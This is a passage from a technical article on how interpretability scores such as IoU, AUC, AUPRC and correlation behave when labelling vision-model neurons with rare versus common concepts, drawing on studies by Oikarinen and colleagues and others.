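| Precision | recall | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | fail |

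INVERT's AUC is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow, and the other AUC is poor at detecting labels that are too broad. Their harmonic mean passes both simulated tests. Dice, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, also passes both, although neither precision nor hit rate does so alone.

Correlation passes only on a representative sample of inputs. Some studies of language models save money by taking half of the sample from the inputs with the highest activations. Correlation then falls in only 60% of the extra-labels cases, because the sample contains few of the inputs where the label is wrong.

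### Why rare concepts cause the failures

If a neuron matches its concept perfectly, halving the label lowers INVERT's AUC by 0.17 when the concept occurs in half of the inputs, 0.026 at 10%, 0.0025 at 1% and 0.00025 at 0.1%. The last drop is below the pass mark of 0.001, so AUC passes at three of the five simulated frequencies, which gives the 60% in the table. IoU drops by 0.5 at every frequency.

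Real neurons show the same pattern. AUC falls for every neuron in both settings that use the fairly common bird attributes, but for only 21% of the ImageNet output neurons, where most classes are rare.

That 21% depends heavily on the pass mark. AUC fell by enough to pass for 78% of the ImageNet neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the mark to 0.0001, but for only 4% when they raised it to 0.01. The share that passed with IoU stayed between 92% and 97%. So AUC usually scores the right label above one that covers only half of it, but by a margin that a few annotation errors could erase.

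Real categories aren't random subsets of each other, so Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the tests with broader and narrower categories from a dictionary hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical, which is true of IoU, correlation and INVERT's AUC. But balanced accuracy with activity treated as the truth improved from 0% to 65% in the extra-labels test, perhaps because the next broader category often has far more than twice as many images.

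### When the mask and the concept differ greatly in size

IoU's average of 93.6% includes one bad result, for the output neurons of the scene classifier, whose IoU scores fell in only 57% of the missing-labels cases. This is probably because the activation mask is much smaller than the concept. IoU is then nearly equal to the hit rate, which stays the same on average when labels are deleted at random.

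Suppose a neuron is active on only 5 images, all from a class of 100. Its IoU is 0.05. After the deletion, 50 labels remain. If 2 of the 5 active images keep their label, the IoU is 2/53 = 0.038, and if 3 do, it is 3/52 = 0.058. The score is about as likely to rise as to fall.

Network Dissection's fixed mask can produce the same situation. The grass channel from earlier is active on 0.5% of the dataset, always on grass, which covers 5%. If the label loses a random half of the grass, the IoU only falls from 0.1 to 0.091. If a concept instead covers 0.01% of the dataset and lies entirely inside the mask, doubling its label at random lowers the IoU from 0.020 to 0.0197, which is too little to count as a fall. IoU falls substantially for both kinds of error only when the mask and the concept are similar in size.

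### Neurons whose function is known

The earlier comparison of IoU and AUC on neurons with known labels came from a second experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, which also tested the other scores. Over ten settings, correlation averaged 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC with activity as truth 0.841, and IoU and Dice 0.814 each. AUC with activity as truth averaged 0.765, and INVERT's AUC averaged 0.757.

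This experiment says more about size than the two tests do, because it compares scores between different concepts. The most useful part is the ImageNet classifier, which Oikarinen and colleagues scored once with its 1,000 classes, all equally common, and once with 400 broader categories added:

| Score | Classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.904 |
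| AUPRC, activity as truth | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| AUPRC, concept as truth | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.083 |

Every score gets worse once the concepts differ in frequency. IoU probably drops more than correlation because it uses the same active share for every neuron, which can't suit both a rare concept like "husky" and a common one like "animal". Precision drops sharply because "animal" is correct for every image that activates a husky neuron. AUPRC with the concept as truth probably drops sharply because a husky neuron tends to rank other dogs and animals highly, and a common concept scores high even by chance.

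Correlation's lead may not extend to hidden neurons. Nearly all of the neurons tested are output neurons or were trained on a known concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may be systematically different. AUPRC also did better than correlation in the three settings where a model, rather than people, supplied the labels.

Only cosine similarity's result changed when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons. It fell from 0.899 to 0.044. This is a defect because the next layer can cancel out the added constant, so it makes no difference to the network. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

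### Why a biased score can pass

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests compare a concept with a part of itself or an enlarged version of itself, so they never compare a small concept, such as a door handle, with a different, large one, such as the sky. The simulated neurons also match their concepts perfectly, and a perfect match has an IoU of 1 at any concept size. The size effects in IoU come from false alarms, misses and unequal masks, which these neurons don't have.

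It is easy to construct a size-biased score that passes these tests, for example by multiplying IoU by (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the concept's coverage. A perfect detector then gets 0.75 for a concept that covers half of the dataset and about 0.5 for a rare one, purely because of size. Halving or doubling the label still lowers the score by at least 0.25 at all five frequencies, so the score passes the simulated tests easily.

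IoU can therefore be biased by concept size and still pass the tests. As shown earlier, a score for rare concepts can't both treat equally skilled channels alike and test labels strictly, so a score that treats those channels alike, such as AUC, is bound to do badly in the missing-labels test.

### The recommended scores and concept size

The next table shows the recommended scores for the three equally skilled channels from earlier. The last two columns give the score of an unrelated channel with a 0.5% mask.

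| Score | 30% concept | 1% concept | 0.1% concept | Chance, 20% concept | Chance, 0.1% concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Dice | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.032 | 0.0022 |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| AUPRC, concept as truth | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
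| Harmonic mean of the two AUCs | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these scores gives equal values for equal skill. But correlation, the mean of the two AUCs, and AUPRC with activity as truth improve on IoU because their chance level is the same for every concept.

The table uses masks, but Oikarinen and colleagues compute correlation from the raw activations. This doesn't remove the dependence on coverage. Suppose activations vary equally on and off the concept, and the concept raises the average by *d* standard deviations. The correlation is then

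$$r=\frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

With *d* = 3, it is 0.81 for a concept that covers 30% of the dataset, 0.29 for 1% and 0.09 for 0.1%. If the activations follow normal curves, the AUC is 0.98 in all three cases.

Correlation also biases weak channels towards large concepts, more strongly than IoU does. The earlier channel, which is active twice as often on a concept as overall, has a correlation of 0.035 with a concept that covers 20% of the dataset and 0.0022 with one that covers 0.1%. The first score is 16 times the second, compared with 6 times for IoU. Switching from IoU to correlation will therefore not produce more labels for small concepts.

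### AUC or AUPRC for rare concepts

AUPRC is often recommended for rare classes. Its chance level changes with the share of positives. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives a chance level of 0.5 for balanced data and 0.09 for data with ten negatives per positive. But when a channel's activity is the ground truth, the positives are the active inputs, so all labels for that channel have the same chance level.

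McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They prove that AUC and AUPRC both average false-alarm rates over the positive examples. AUC weights these rates equally, while AUPRC divides each one by the share of inputs above the threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more than errors further down.

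The ranking of seven images from the previous section illustrates the difference. The images, from highest to lowest activation, are dog, other, dog, other, dog, other, other. The AUC is 0.75 and the AUPRC is 0.76. Swapping either the second and third images or the fourth and fifth raises the AUC to 0.83. The first swap raises the AUPRC to 0.87, but the second raises it only to 0.81.

AUPRC's extra weight on the highest activations may be desirable for labelling channels, since researchers usually look at those activations. But it can also favour groups in the data with a larger share of positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version, made the ranking of the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUC improved both about equally. Broden's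 five source collections could act as such groups, in which case AUPRC would mostly reflect the collection where the concept is common.

### Precision at a fixed frequency

Another way to compare concepts is to recalculate precision as if they were all equally common. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) did this in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* for detectors that draw boxes around objects. Their test images contained 4,528 people but 244 cows. With equal detection rates and equal numbers of false alarms, precision would be much higher for people, so Hoiem and colleagues replaced both object counts with the same constant, about 743.

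A class can look easier to detect because it is more frequent, and normalising for frequency can reverse the ranking. One detector had an average precision of 0.41 for people and 0.21 for cows before normalisation, and 0.21 for people and 0.31 for cows afterwards.

This removes the effect of frequency but not the effect of the objects' size in the image. Another detector's normalised precision was 0.02 for the smallest tenth of aeroplanes and 0.47 for medium-sized ones. Hoiem and colleagues found that size was the best single predictor of performance. Small objects may really be harder to detect, but a box also needs an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object to count as correct, and the same error in position lowers the IoU more for a small object.

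Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a general formula. In terms of the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and a chosen reference frequency *p*₀, the recalculated precision is

$$\text{precision}_{p_0}=\frac{h\,p_0}{h\,p_0+f(1-p_0)}$$

In their simulation, the share of positives fell from 50% to 0.1% while the task's difficulty stayed the same. Dice and AUPRC changed greatly, but the recalculated versions stayed almost constant. On credit-card fraud data, the recalculation formula also closely matched the average from randomly discarding examples until the classes had the desired ratio.

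The same substitution works for IoU, and resembles the adjustment that Raina and colleagues made for brain lesions:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{p_0}=\frac{h}{1+f\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}}$$

With *p*₀ = 1%, all three equally skilled channels get 0.15. An always-active mask gets 0.01 for every concept, so a free threshold no longer favours large ones. (With a fixed 0.5% mask, the hit rate for a concept that covers 20% of the dataset still can't exceed 2.5%.)

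This score would even pass the simulated missing-labels test, although the margin depends on *p*₀. For a perfect detector of a concept in 0.01% of inputs, halving the label lowers the score by 0.048 if *p*₀ is 0.1%, by 0.005 if it is 1% and by 0.00005 if it is 50%. A low reference frequency makes the score fall more when labels are too narrow, but it also makes false alarms greatly reduce the scores for common concepts. At *p*₀ = 0.1%, the channel for the 30% concept scores only 0.018, compared with an IoU of 0.81.

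Siblini and colleagues recommend setting the reference frequency *p*₀ close to the actual frequency, but no single value is close for both door handles and sky. In their comparison on four very unbalanced datasets, scores recalculated with *p*₀ at 50% ranked models more like AUC than like the original scores. The choice of *p*₀ therefore largely determines whether the score behaves like AUC or like IoU.

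### Few examples and faulty labels

When a concept is rare, there is also less evidence for estimating any score. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) studied how quickly estimates of each score settle as the number of inputs grows. One of their simulated neurons has a concept that occurs in 0.1% of inputs, a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.049, nearly the same rates as the equally skilled channel with the rarest concept. For this neuron, the errors in AUC and the hit rate were much larger than those in IoU and precision.

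This comparison appears to favor IoU because it uses absolute errors, and the true IoU is only 0.018. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, about 10 show the concept, so the standard error is roughly 0.05 for an AUC of 0.92 (5% of the score) and 0.006 for the IoU (33% of the score). Yan and colleagues also found that AUC did significantly better on the output neurons of a real ImageNet classifier than in the simulation.

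They also repeated Network Dissection on 100 random resamples of the data to see how often a neuron's label changes. On average, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 79% of the resamples for a ResNet-50, 91% for a vision transformer and 28% for a ConvNeXt network. Resampling can expose a label that depends on a few images, but not a bias towards large concepts, because that bias is present in every resample.

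Errors in the labels also do more damage to the scores of rare concepts. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used correlation to score labels, relying on paid raters who were wrong about 13% of the time. They warn that even a small error rate can ruin the correlation for a rare concept, because false positives outnumber true ones. With a single rater per image, a channel that detects a concept perfectly would get a correlation of 0.71 if the concept occurs in 30% of images and 0.07 if it occurs in 0.1%. Its other scores would also be low for the rarer concept, with an IoU of 0.007 and an INVERT AUC of 0.503.

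They remedy this by asking several raters and combining the answers with Bayes' rule, starting from a low prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, while three out of three "yes" answers raise it to 75%. They also show raters more of the images that are likely to matter and reweight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Together, these cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.
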